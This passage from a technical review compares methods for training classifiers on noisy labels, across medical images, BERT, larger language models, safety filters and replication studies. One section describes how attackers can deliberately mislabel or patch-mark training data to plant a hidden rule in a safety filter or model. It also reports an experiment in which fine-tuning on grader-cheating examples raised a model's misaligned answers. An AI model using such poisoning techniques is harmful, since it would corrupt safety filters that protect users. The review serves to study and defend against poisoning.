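| BloodMNIST | Blood cells, eight types | 17,092 | Injected: instance-dependent |
| OrganCMNIST | CT slices, eleven organs | 23,660 | Injected: instance-dependent |
| DRTiD | Retinas, five grades of disease | 3,100 | Community health workers |
| Kaggle DR+ | Retinas, five grades of disease | 88,702 | Clinical grading |
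| CheXpert | Chest X-rays, five conditions | 224,316 | Software that reads radiology reports |

Injected noise came at 20%, 50% and 90%. Seven of the ten methods need a short description:

- Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR are variants of co-teaching. In Co-teaching+, for example, the two networks learn only from examples on which they disagree.
- DISC selects images by the network's confidence in each one and relabels some of the rest.
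- CDR restrains the parameters that it judges to be fitting wrong labels.
- T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate the transition matrix.

The only robust loss is symmetric cross-entropy. Neither Lq nor a truncated loss took part.

Ma and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy averaged over the last five epochs. Under uniform noise, Co-teaching+ led with 64.6%, and cross-entropy scored 48.8%. On the three datasets with real noise, symmetric cross-entropy led with 54.1%, cross-entropy scored 49.7%, and DivideMix came last with 38.8%. They conclude that methods that do well on synthetic noise often fail on real medical noise.

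### Testing the reversal

The uniform-noise ranking comes only from PathMNIST, and the real-noise ranking only from DRTiD, Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert. The datasets differ in image type, size and class balance, as well as in the source of the label errors. The table shows both rankings alongside two other results from the same benchmark. The PathMNIST figures are averages over the three noise levels.

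| Method | PathMNIST, uniform | PathMNIST, instance-dependent | DermaMNIST, instance-dependent, 20% | Three real-noise datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching+ | 64.6% | 59.5% | 66.9% | 39.3% |
| DivideMix | 63.2% | 60.1% | 66.7% | 38.8% |
| DISC | 61.4% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 43.5% |
| Co-teaching | 60.4% | 64.2% | 73.1% | 45.3% |
| CoDis | 57.0% | 62.4% | 72.8% | 42.7% |
| CDR | 52.6% | 54.7% | 82.0% | 52.2% |
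| Symmetric cross-entropy | 52.4% | 53.3% | 77.4% | 54.1% |
| VolMinNet | 51.5% | 50.8% | 71.2% | 43.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.8% | 52.6% | 80.0% | 49.7% |
| T-Revision | 48.6% | 50.5% | 72.5% | 43.8% |
| JoCoR | 47.1% | 51.0% | 71.8% | 46.5% |

When the noise changes from uniform to instance-dependent on the same PathMNIST images, the same five methods remain the top five, though Co-teaching+ drops from first to fourth. All five select examples. This is a mild test of realistic noise because, in Ma and colleagues' program, only the choice of wrong class depends on the image. The program draws each image's chance of error at random around the nominal rate, so hard images are no more likely than easy ones to get a wrong label.

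Results on DermaMNIST suggest a different cause, class imbalance. With 20% injected noise, every method that selects examples scored below cross-entropy, and Co-teaching+ and DivideMix came last, as they did on the real-noise datasets. The reversal can therefore occur without human labelling errors. Most images in DermaMNIST belong to one class. Early in training, co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled examples of two rare classes because their losses were higher than those of most mislabelled images, and its accuracy on both classes was zero.

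Ma and colleagues also cut PathMNIST down so that its largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. With 50% instance-dependent noise, co-teaching's gain over cross-entropy fell from 30.0 points to 15.8, and DivideMix's from 25.8 to 15.2. Both methods still beat cross-entropy, so this kind of imbalance explains at most part of the reversal. The smaller training set may also have reduced the gains.

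The noise rate is another difference. On PathMNIST with 20% uniform noise, symmetric cross-entropy scored 90.9% and Co-teaching+ 91.1%. The wide gap between their averages comes from the 50% level, where symmetric cross-entropy fell to 58.8% and Co-teaching+ stayed at 91.9%. At 90% noise, no method exceeded 11%. By Ma and colleagues' formula, the correct label is then rarer than each wrong one when there are nine classes, so the scores at this level, which make up a third of the average, are close to chance. If the real datasets have modest noise rates, a ranking that depends on the 50% level is a poor guide to performance on them. Co-teaching and its variants also need the noise rate as a setting, and experimenters have to guess it for real data.

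The real-noise average also combines very different results. Symmetric cross-entropy beat cross-entropy by 9.7 points on DRTiD, 3.4 on CheXpert and 0.3 on Kaggle DR+. More than two-thirds of its average lead thus comes from DRTiD, which has 1,600 training images and where cross-entropy would have won if Ma and colleagues had ranked by best epoch.

They also tried to repair the methods that select examples. They smoothed the labels during warm-up, added the robust part of symmetric cross-entropy to the loss, and set a separate selection threshold for each class according to its size. With these changes DISC rose from 43.5% to 55.5% on the three real-noise datasets, above symmetric cross-entropy. They made all the changes at once, so it is unclear whether the separate thresholds produced the gain, but its size shows that real label errors were not the only reason DISC had done badly.

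Only two comparisons on these datasets change the labels and nothing else. One compares human errors with matched synthetic errors on CIFAR-N. The other compares uniform with instance-dependent noise on PathMNIST, and involves no errors made by people. On CIFAR-N, co-teaching did better relative to cross-entropy with the human errors than with the synthetic ones, the opposite of the LNMBench reversal. DRTiD would allow a similar test on medical images because it has both health workers' grades and expert consensus. Researchers could inject errors into the expert grades at the health workers' rates, then train every method on both the health workers' grades and the altered expert grades.

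## Pre-trained models, text classifiers and safety filters

Most of the experiments so far used image networks trained from random starting parameters. Engineers now usually start with a network already trained on a huge collection of text or images, and add a new last layer for their own classes. They then either train the whole network briefly on their labelled examples (fine-tuning) or keep the old part fixed and train only the new layer (frozen features). Because a pre-trained network already represents similar inputs in similar ways, it may learn the general pattern before it memorises many wrong labels, in which case a robust loss would improve accuracy less.

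### BERT with injected errors and with keyword errors

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in words hidden from ordinary text. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on four datasets. They added wrong labels to two English benchmarks, AG-News (108,000 news items in four topics) and IMDB (21,246 positive or negative film reviews). The other two were small sets of Hausa and Yorùbá news texts labelled by keyword rules, such as a list of African countries and their capitals for the label "Africa". Comparison with human labels showed that 50.4% of the Hausa labels and 33.3% of the Yorùbá labels were wrong.

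They compared plain fine-tuning with four remedies: loss correction with the true transition matrix, loss correction with a learned matrix, co-teaching with the true noise rate, and label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes. They did not test a truncated loss. They used early stopping for every method, choosing the epoch that did best on noisy validation labels.

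Plain BERT was fairly robust to injected noise. On AG-News, its accuracy fell only about 10 points when 70% of the labels were wrong. The best noise-handling method beat plain BERT by less than 4 points in every injected-noise setting, and the benefit was obvious only at high noise rates. The keyword errors lowered accuracy much more, by up to 35 points in Hausa, yet the best method gained less than 1.5 points with these errors.

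The losses help to explain this. At the stopping point on AG-News with 70% uniform noise, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one more than 90% of the time. With the keyword labels, wrong and right labels were much harder to tell apart by loss, and none of the remedies separated them better. A keyword rule makes the same mistake whenever the same word appears, so BERT can learn the mistake as a pattern. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) treated BERT's robustness to random errors as settled and tested only more realistic errors.

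### A weak baseline and a large gain

*Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains, some on the same data. It tests symmetric cross-entropy, a robust loss, alongside co-teaching and its own method, NoiseAL, in which two small models flag suspect labels and ChatGPT replaces them. The last three rows of the table are datasets with real label errors.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Plain BERT | Symmetric cross-entropy | Co-teaching | NoiseAL |
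|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 40%, uniform | 64.9% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 91.7% |
| AG-News | 40%, uniform | 84.4% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 93.1% |
| IMDB | 40%, instance-dependent | 74.7% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 22.9%, real | 64.8% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| TREC (types of question) | 38.6%, real | 67.3% | 68.1% | 66.6% | 78.8% |
| SemEval | 16.0%, real | 71.4% | 74.8% | 72.1% | 81.5% |

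With 40% uniform noise on IMDB, symmetric cross-entropy gained 18.7 points. In the 2022 study, no remedy gained as much as 4 points under any injected noise. The baselines probably account for most of the difference. With two classes and 40% of the labels flipped, a network that has memorised its labels scores about 60%. The plain BERT baseline for symmetric cross-entropy scored 64.9%, so it had probably trained well past its peak. Early stopping alone would have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

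On the three datasets with real errors, symmetric cross-entropy gained 1.1, 0.8 and 3.4 points, with a run-to-run variation of 2.3 points in the last case. NoiseAL gained 6 to 12 points because it gets new labels from ChatGPT, whereas a robust loss can discount a wrong label but not correct it. In a test on the question dataset with 20% class-dependent noise, the small models flagged 915 questions in the final epoch. ChatGPT's relabelling raised the number of these with the right label from 133 to 907.

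### Label errors in larger language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests three language models that generate text. In its classification task, each model judged whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative after training on data with some of the labels flipped.

| Model | Parameters | No errors | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
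| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so single results can be off by several points. With 40% flipped, Qwen2's accuracy fell close to the level of guessing, a drop too large to be chance. Typing errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point, even when 40% of the training texts contained them.

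For the two larger models the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Earlier work had found such methods more robust to label noise than full fine-tuning, and explained this by their having fewer trainable parameters, which limits memorisation. A check on GPT-2 with 40% of labels flipped did not support this finding, as LoRA reached 73.9% and full fine-tuning 75.5%.

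Wrong answers that disagree with one another sometimes did much less harm. Replacing 40% of the French translations in a translation task with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, only from 52.0 to 50.4. But random answers in a question-answering task lowered Qwen2's score by 18 points, so cancellation is not the whole explanation. The study shows that pre-training does not remove the problem, but it did not test robust losses, so it does not show how much of the damage they would repair.

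### LANE: lowering weights instead of dropping examples

Sosea and Caragea (2026) object in *LANE* that methods which remove high-loss examples also remove difficult ones with correct labels. Their method keeps every example and gives the most suspect ones less weight.

LANE uses the margin, which is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is negative when another class scores higher than the labelled one. The error is less serious if the two classes are close in meaning, so a second network estimates their similarity and LANE divides negative margins by it. In one of the paper's examples, a text labelled "fear" has a margin of −0.6. The adjusted margin is −0.67 if the highest-scoring class is "anger" and −1.15 if it is "trust".

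LANE then averages each example's adjusted margins over training so far. Let m be this average for one example, and let μ and σ be the mean and spread of all the negative averages. Examples with m above μ keep full weight, even if the model still gets them wrong. The others get the weight

exp(−(m − μ)²/(2σ²)),

which is 0.61 one spread below the mean and 0.14 two spreads below it. This is a softer cut than truncation, and it depends on the whole training history instead of the current probability.

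Sosea and Caragea fine-tuned BERT on ten text datasets covering emotions, reviews and topics, with five runs per result. They used both the published labels and a version with 20% of the labels randomly shuffled. The table gives the average gain over plain BERT across the ten datasets, combining accuracy and F1 scores. Peer loss is a robust loss that subtracts the loss on randomly re-paired texts and labels. AUM removes examples with low average margins, and DISC selects examples by the model's confidence.

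| Method | Published labels | 20% shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Peer loss | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| AUM | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| DISC | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| LANE | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The three older methods gained about two points with injected errors but nothing on the published labels. Nobody knows how many of the published labels are wrong, and the test labels come from the same annotators, so a method could be marked wrong for rejecting a common annotator mistake. Still, anyone who relied on the injected-error results would wrongly expect a gain on the published labels.

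In the injected-noise experiments, shuffling 20% of the labels cut plain BERT's F1 on Empathetic Dialogues, a set of conversations labelled by emotion, from 58.5 to 11.6. Something else in the set-up probably contributed, because the same model tolerated 70% noise on AG-News, and the larger number of classes in Empathetic Dialogues should not account for so large a difference.

LANE gained on all ten published datasets, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Besides weighting examples, it trains on paraphrased copies of the texts and uses an extra loss that pulls examples of the same class together, either of which might help even with perfect labels. On the four datasets where Sosea and Caragea switched off only the weighting, the average gain fell from about 2.2 points to 0.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the weights, though results vary by one or two points between runs. Training LANE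 takes about 1.8 times as much computation as training plain BERT.

### Frozen image features

Freezing the pre-trained network leaves few parameters to train, which should limit memorisation. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (Li and Wang, 2026) compared eight methods on five medical image datasets, with three pre-trained networks, two kinds of injected noise and five noise rates from 0% to 40%. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 6,000 training runs.

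No method was best in all 150 conditions. Early-learning regularisation, which holds a network to its own early predictions, came first in 49. A method that keeps examples by agreement had the best average rank, 2.51 out of eight. Choosing the wrong method lost 4.5 points on clean data and 18.8 points at 40% class-dependent noise.

The agreement method first trains a linear classifier on all the examples and keeps only those whose label matches the classifier's top answer. It then trains a small network on those examples and filters again by that network's answers. Finally, it trains another network on the remaining examples to make the final predictions. Truncation at k = 0.5 is a stricter version of the same filter, because it keeps only labels with more than half the probability, which are always the top answer. Li and Wang did not test a truncated loss, so the agreement method is the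 closest to one in the benchmark.

The paper's first version, *Beyond Small-Loss* (2026), gives details of two of the datasets. ISIC2019 contains 25,331 skin photographs in eight classes, and the largest class has 54 times as many images as the smallest. BloodMNIST, the blood-cell set that LNMBench also uses, has more evenly sized classes. The table gives balanced accuracy, the share of images recognised in each class, averaged over the classes. The features come from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

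| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Agreement | Early-learning regularisation | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, none | 68.4% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| Skin, uniform 40% | 45.4% | 51.9% | 55.6% | 50.5% |
| Skin, class-dependent 40% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Blood, none | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Blood, uniform 40% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| Blood, class-dependent 40% | 82.3% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.1% |

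Cross-entropy lost 23 points on the skin images under uniform noise despite freezing. Class sizes probably explain part of this drop. The dataset has 239 images of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. With 40% uniform noise, about 143 of them keep their label and about 1,430 images of other conditions receive it, so about nine in ten "dermatofibroma" labels are wrong.

All three robust methods in the table also lowered accuracy on clean skin images, by 2.4 points for agreement and up to 5.2 for co-teaching, while label smoothing raised it by 0.9. At 40% class-dependent noise, the gain from agreement was 3.1 points with DINOv2, 6.7 with an older ImageNet network and −0.3 with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and their captions.

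Li and Wang argue that small-loss selection fails on frozen features because the loss distributions for correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%, against the 20% to 30% they cite for partly trainable networks. In their own test, however, small-loss selection did better than agreement selection. When both picked the same number of examples under 40% uniform noise, 95.2% of the small-loss picks had correct labels, against 82.2% of the agreement picks. Under class-dependent noise, the gap narrowed to 82.2% against 79.2%, and random picking would have scored 60%.

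The more serious failure was on rare classes. Under 40% class-dependent noise on the skin images, co-teaching had an overall accuracy of 68% but recognised none of the test images in the three rarest classes, one of which is squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer. Cross-entropy recognised 50% to 72% of the images in each of these classes. As on the skin lesions in LNMBench, co-teaching discarded rare classes because their losses were high. The failure occurred with all three pre-trained networks, but not on the blood cells. Li and Wang attribute it to class imbalance combined with class-dependent noise, which fits these results, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

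### Where a safety filter's labels come from

A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a message to or from a chatbot is harmful. It usually starts from a pre-trained language model, harmful messages are a minority of its inputs, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. The conditions that hurt co-teaching on skin images are therefore common in safety filtering.

Labels for text classifiers and safety filters come from crowds, language models or both. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used data from a security company in which three people and three language models had labelled every item. Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million online comments, records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Researchers have to choose a cut-off for treating a comment as toxic, and that choice affects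 which labels count as wrong.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, audited 11 datasets for training harmlessness classifiers, seven of them built from Civil Comments and four from conversations with chatbots. Their program, Docta, works without human checking:

1. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
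2. It counts how often the labels of neighbouring texts agree and estimates the transition matrix from those counts.
3. Within each class, it flags the texts whose neighbours' labels disagree most with their own, up to the number of errors that the matrix implies.
4. It corrects the flagged labels.

The program changed an average of 6.16% of the labels, from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's Harmless conversations. These figures are estimates, since people did not verify all the changes. The 15.1% figure is partly an artefact of how the team labelled the data. The Harmless data consist of pairs of conversations in which a person marked the less harmful one. The team split the pairs and labelled that conversation harmless and the other harmful, so if both were harmful, one got a wrong label. When the team kept the pairs together, the program flagged 5.4% of them.

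To measure how the corrections affected a classifier, they fine-tuned BERT once on the raw labels and once on the corrected ones. The fairest of their large comparisons uses only test texts on which the raw and corrected labels agree, so both classifiers are scored against the same labels. The first four rows of the table show F1 scores on Civil Comments, and the last four show accuracies on conversations.

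| Task | Raw labels | Corrected labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 72.5 | 74.3 | 1.8 |
| Severe toxicity | 8.3 | 26.5 | 18.3 |
| Identity attack | 55.4 | 64.8 | 9.4 |
| Threat | 37.6 | 51.0 | 13.3 |
| BeaverTails | 91.6% | 92.1% | 0.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 90.2% | 91.3% | 1.1 |
| Red-Team | 82.1% | 82.9% | 0.8 |
| Harmless | 48.0% | 63.2% | 15.2 |

Correction helped most where the raw classifier was weakest, including on the Harmless conversations, where that classifier had done no better than guessing. On the other three conversation datasets, the gains were about a point or less. This test leaves out every disputed text, the texts on which the two sets of labels would train a classifier to give different answers. A smaller test of general toxicity included disputed texts. It used 2,000 comments, half of them flagged by the program, and people settled the disputed labels. Correction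 raised BERT's F1 from 47.3 to 53.9 and GPT-2's from 41.3 to 55.2. Flagged comments are far more common in this sample than in ordinary data, so the gains in normal use would be smaller.

### Rare harmful messages

Truncation drops suspect labels during training, but it can't fully replace such an audit for a safety filter, because it can also drop correct labels on unusual harmful messages. Suppose a training set has 10,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful, and 50 of the harmful ones use coded wording that the model has hardly seen. The raters label all 200 correctly but also mark 2% of the harmless messages, 196 of them, as harmful. After the warm-up, the model gives the label "harmful" a probability of 0.1 on both the 50 coded messages and the 196 mistakes, so any threshold that drops the mistakes also drops the coded messages.

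Truncation at 0.5 removes all the wrong labels along with every example of the coded wording, so the finished filter lets coded messages through. This might not show up in accuracy. On a test set with the same mix, missing the coded messages lowers accuracy by only half a point. If dropping the wrong labels also stops the filter from flagging 1% of harmless messages, that adds about one point, and the filter scores higher overall despite missing the coded messages. Under Lq with q = 0.7, each coded message would keep a pull of 0.18, and because all 50 pull in the same direction, the network might still learn them.

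An example from Cheng and colleagues shows how such a blind spot can arise. A chatbot's reply explains how to reach the dark web and adds a warning that begins "I must remind you that". Harmless replies often contain this phrase, so a classifier may learn to associate it with safety. The classifier then fits the reply's "toxic" label poorly, so a truncated loss would ignore one of the few examples that could correct the mistake. Cheng and colleagues instead keep all the annotators' labels and learn a weight for each. They tune the weights on 1,000 examples with trusted labels to reduce the loss on whichever group of texts the classifier handles worst. They report better accuracy than the existing methods they tried, both on average and on the worst group.

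Correcting labels to match those of neighbouring examples has a related weakness. A coded harmful message surrounded by harmless look-alikes may get the label "harmless", which is worse than dropping it from training. Neither team trained a filter with a truncated loss, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### Labels corrupted on purpose

People who want a filter to miss certain messages may deliberately corrupt its training labels. A loss that ignores surprising examples offers no guarantee against this, because the theorems on noise tolerance require the correct label to be the most common one for each kind of input. Careless labeling often meets this condition, but an adversary can mislabel every example of one narrow kind, such as messages containing a particular phrase, while keeping the overall noise rate tiny.

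Truncation can strengthen such an attack, as it strengthened the effect of the wrong labels on the blurred foxes. If a phrase always comes with the same wrong label, a model can learn the association during warm-up. Pruning then keeps the wrongly labelled messages and drops a correctly labelled message that contains the phrase. Limiting each example's influence does not prevent this, because the corrupted examples all push the model in the same direction. Some attacks need no wrong labels and instead add a hidden mark to correctly labelled examples.

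More clean data is not a reliable defence either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and 500 corrupted images. The corrupted images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. When the team added the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7, although no images of those digits had been corrupted in training.

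Next they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. This cut the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 4%, but the network now called 60.5% of digits with the patch a 7, compared with at most 0.3% of those without it. In the first dataset, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so either the shape or the patch could explain the label. Adding the clean images left the patch as the only explanation. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the effect depends on what the clean data contain.

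A truncated loss might have stopped this attack. The network could already classify digits, so a patched 3 labelled 7 would have started with a very low probability, and a loss truncated from the first step would have ignored it. But it would also ignore genuine corrections to the network's mistakes, and an attacker who knew about the threshold could choose images that the network already gave a moderate probability of being sevens. Clarke and colleagues did not test robust losses.

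They found the same pattern in language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading script, each with an instruction to cheat. When all the examples showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%.

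Dilution does work in some conditions. In another of their experiments, unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect, and extra clean data weakened it once a training batch held fewer than one corrupted example on average. The language-model results come from two small models and purpose-built data. But a corrupted batch that looks harmless when engineers train on it alone may still teach a model a hidden rule once they mix it with good data of the same kind. Testing each supplier's labels separately can therefore miss the problem.

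## Replications, baselines and the choice of measure

A gain is a method's accuracy minus the baseline's, so it can come from a weak baseline rather than a strong method. In most of the studies above, the team that proposed a method also trained the baseline. Two other teams have repeated such experiments and published the results in ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research. Many robust methods scored about as well as in the original experiments, but plain cross-entropy often scored much better than it had originally.

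### The CIFAR-N benchmark, repeated

Hudovernik, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Noisy Labels [Re]visited*, repeated the study in which paid workers relabelled CIFAR images. They confirmed its three main claims: human errors depend on the image as well as on its class, networks fit human errors sooner than synthetic ones, and robust methods do worse on human errors than on matched synthetic ones. However, the third claim did not hold up with the settings described in the original paper, where Wei and colleagues wrote that every method had the same training procedure. The replication's code, which Klemen Vovk hosts as *Reproduction of "Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited"*, has separate scripts for that set-up, for what it calls the original settings, and for the replicators' own version.

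The table compares the two sets of results on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N. Gains are in points over cross-entropy from the same team.

| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, replication | Gain, original | Gain, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7% | 83.9% | | |
| VolMinNet | 80.5% | 80.9% | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Co-teaching | 83.8% | 80.9% | 6.1 | −3.0 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 82.4% | 5.6 | −1.5 |
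| Early-learning regularisation | 83.6% | 87.9% | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 93.1% | 14.9 | 9.2 |

VolMinNet, Co-teaching+ and DivideMix came within a point of their original scores. Cross-entropy's score rose by 6.2 points, which turned three of the five gains into losses. SOP, which gives each training example extra parameters to absorb a possible label error, scored 83.7%, about the same as cross-entropy.

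CIFAR-100N shows the same pattern. In the replication, cross-entropy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%, co-teaching went from 4.9 points ahead of it to 6.7 behind, and DivideMix's lead shrank from 15.6 points to 9.7. Cross-entropy did not improve on clean CIFAR-100, where it scored 76.2% in the replication and 76.7% in the original. Its gain on noisy labels therefore probably comes from something that affects memorisation, such as the step-size schedule, the weight decay or the epoch at which the team measured accuracy, rather than from a better training recipe in general.

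Early-learning regularisation is the closest method in the table to a change of loss, and it still showed a gain in the replication, of 4.0 points on the worst labels and about 2.0 on the three sets with one worker's answer per image. The replication's results do not include Lq, so nobody has checked its original 3.0-point gain on the worst labels in this way. Lq's original accuracy of 80.7% is below the replication's cross-entropy result, but better settings might have raised Lq's accuracy too.

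Later papers often copy baselines instead of running them again. *ε-Softmax* (2025) lists cross-entropy at 77.69% on the worst labels, with a standard deviation of 1.55, exactly as in the original. Copying is reasonable if the new method runs under the original settings, as the paper says it does. But anyone who trains a new method with better settings and compares it with the copied figure will credit the method with up to six points that cross-entropy would also have gained from those settings.

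Hu and Ma report a third value for the same labels, 61.8%, from their smaller eight-layer network. Cross-entropy has scored 61.8%, 77.7% and 83.9% on one set of 50,000 labels, a range of 22 points, while the three teams report standard deviations of 0.2, 1.6 and 0.1. Those deviations measure how much a result changes when one team reruns its own code, not how much it changes with another team's network, schedule or weight decay. Independent checks are also rare because papers use so many different datasets and networks. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) counted more than 40 datasets and 47 network designs across about 50 papers.

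### Partially Huberised losses, repeated

Partially Huberised cross-entropy, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, caps the factor 1/p at τ. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, wrote their own code for all of the 2020 paper's experiments and used over 550 GPU hours. The table gives the results at 60% uniform noise, averaged over three runs, with τ = 2 on CIFAR-10 and τ = 10 elsewhere.

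| Dataset | Cross-entropy, original | Cross-entropy, replication | Partially Huberised, original | Partially Huberised, replication | Gain, original | Gain, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.1% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 44.0% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.4% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 24.3% | 7.1 | −2.4 |

In the replication, the large gain on CIFAR-10 held up and the other two disappeared. Lq's gain over cross-entropy fell from 18.5 points to 13.6 on CIFAR-100, and from 19.4 to 9.3 on CIFAR-10.

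The original team used one corrupted copy of each dataset for all its runs, so an unlucky draw of wrong labels could have lowered its baseline. Mizrahi and colleagues checked this by corrupting the labels in four different ways. Cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 scored between 26.7% and 27.1% each time, far above the original 11.4%. They think a difference in the networks more likely explains the gap. The original team confirmed that it had removed some early layers from the standard ResNet-50 but could not say which, so the replication's network may have had more parameters.

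The paper also contained mistakes that no reader could have spotted. It gave a weight decay ten times larger than the team had used, and it did not say which type of momentum (carrying over part of the previous training step) they had chosen. For the experiments on artificial points, it gave thresholds of 1.0 and 2.0, but the team had used other values, such as 0.26 and 1.36 in one experiment. At a threshold of 1.0, the Huberised loss in that experiment is identical to the ordinary loss, so a reader who followed the paper would have compared a loss with itself. Mizrahi and colleagues got the correct values by asking the original team, which answered promptly and in detail.

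With the corrected thresholds, the replication supported the theory. The artificial dataset follows Long and Servedio's construction. The replication did not match the original graph at the stated 45% noise but matched it almost exactly at 20%, where the partially Huberised loss classified every test point correctly and the two convex losses did no better than chance.

Partial Huberisation failed on CIFAR-100 because τ = 10 was too low. With 100 classes, the model initially gives each label a probability of about 0.01. At that probability, τ = 10 cuts the pull from 0.99 to 0.10, which slows the learning of correct labels as well as wrong ones, while τ = 50 cuts it only to 0.50. After τ = 10 failed, Mizrahi and colleagues tried τ = 50 as an extra experiment. The loss then matched cross-entropy on clean labels (75.4%) and beat it by 3.3 points at 40% noise and 0.2 points at 60%. A suitable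 τ therefore exists, but an engineer with noisy data would need some way to find it.

### Which epoch counts

The gain also depends on when in training researchers measure accuracy. Ma and colleagues recorded three scores for every run in LNMBench, their medical benchmark. The best score is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. The validation-selected score is the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels. The last score is the average test accuracy over the final five epochs. The table gives all three scores for the bowel-tissue images of PathMNIST with 50% uniform label noise, with the gain over cross-entropy in brackets.

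| Method | Best epoch | Validation-selected epoch | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 94.6% (0.8) | 94.3% (1.3) | 58.8% (6.6) |
| Co-teaching | 92.8% (−1.0) | 87.7% (−5.3) | 82.8% (30.5) |
| DivideMix | 95.3% (1.4) | 90.2% (−2.8) | 91.3% (39.0) |

In the same training runs, DivideMix beats cross-entropy by 39 points if cross-entropy is trained to the end, but loses to it by three if cross-entropy is stopped early. Although half the labels were wrong, a noisy validation set was enough to find an epoch within a point of cross-entropy's best. The 39-point gain is therefore what an engineer would see if they otherwise trained to the end without checking performance along the way.

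The score at the last epoch can also hide a gain. With 50% instance-dependent noise on the same images, symmetric cross-entropy scored 56.2% at the last epoch and plain cross-entropy scored 56.5%. At the epoch selected by validation, they scored 90.4% and 76.3%. The 14-point lead disappeared by the end of training because the network memorised the wrong labels.

The best score is the least useful of the three for estimating how well a method would perform in practice, because finding the best epoch requires clean test labels. It also favours methods whose accuracy varies a lot between epochs, since it takes the highest value. The last score is a fair test of whether a method can run unattended. The validation-selected score comes closest to ordinary practice, and using it changes LNMBench's ranking on real errors. Ma and colleagues ranked methods by the last score, which put symmetric cross-entropy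 at the top and DivideMix at the bottom. The table shows each score averaged over the three datasets with real errors.

| Method | Best epoch | Validation-selected epoch | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.4% | 53.6% | 49.7% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 58.0% | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| CDR | 55.5% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| DivideMix | 51.5% | 51.2% | 38.8% |
| Co-teaching | 49.4% | 45.1% | 45.3% |

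By the validation-selected score, cross-entropy ranks first and DivideMix fourth, leaving out the version of DISC that Ma and colleagues modified to handle unbalanced classes. That version scored higher than cross-entropy, at 56.1%. Cross-entropy's lead over symmetric cross-entropy is too small to mean much, particularly as each scores higher on some datasets. Robust losses beat cross-entropy on real medical labeling errors only when the score is taken at the end of training.

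Selecting an epoch with noisy validation labels does not always work well. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, cross-entropy scored 43.1% at its best epoch, 37.1% at the last epoch and 34.3% at the epoch that validation selected. Radiologists labelled the test images, but software that reads reports labelled the training images. If the validation labels contain the software's systematic mistakes, a network that learns those mistakes scores higher in validation. Uniform errors do much less harm because they do not change the ranking of the epochs.

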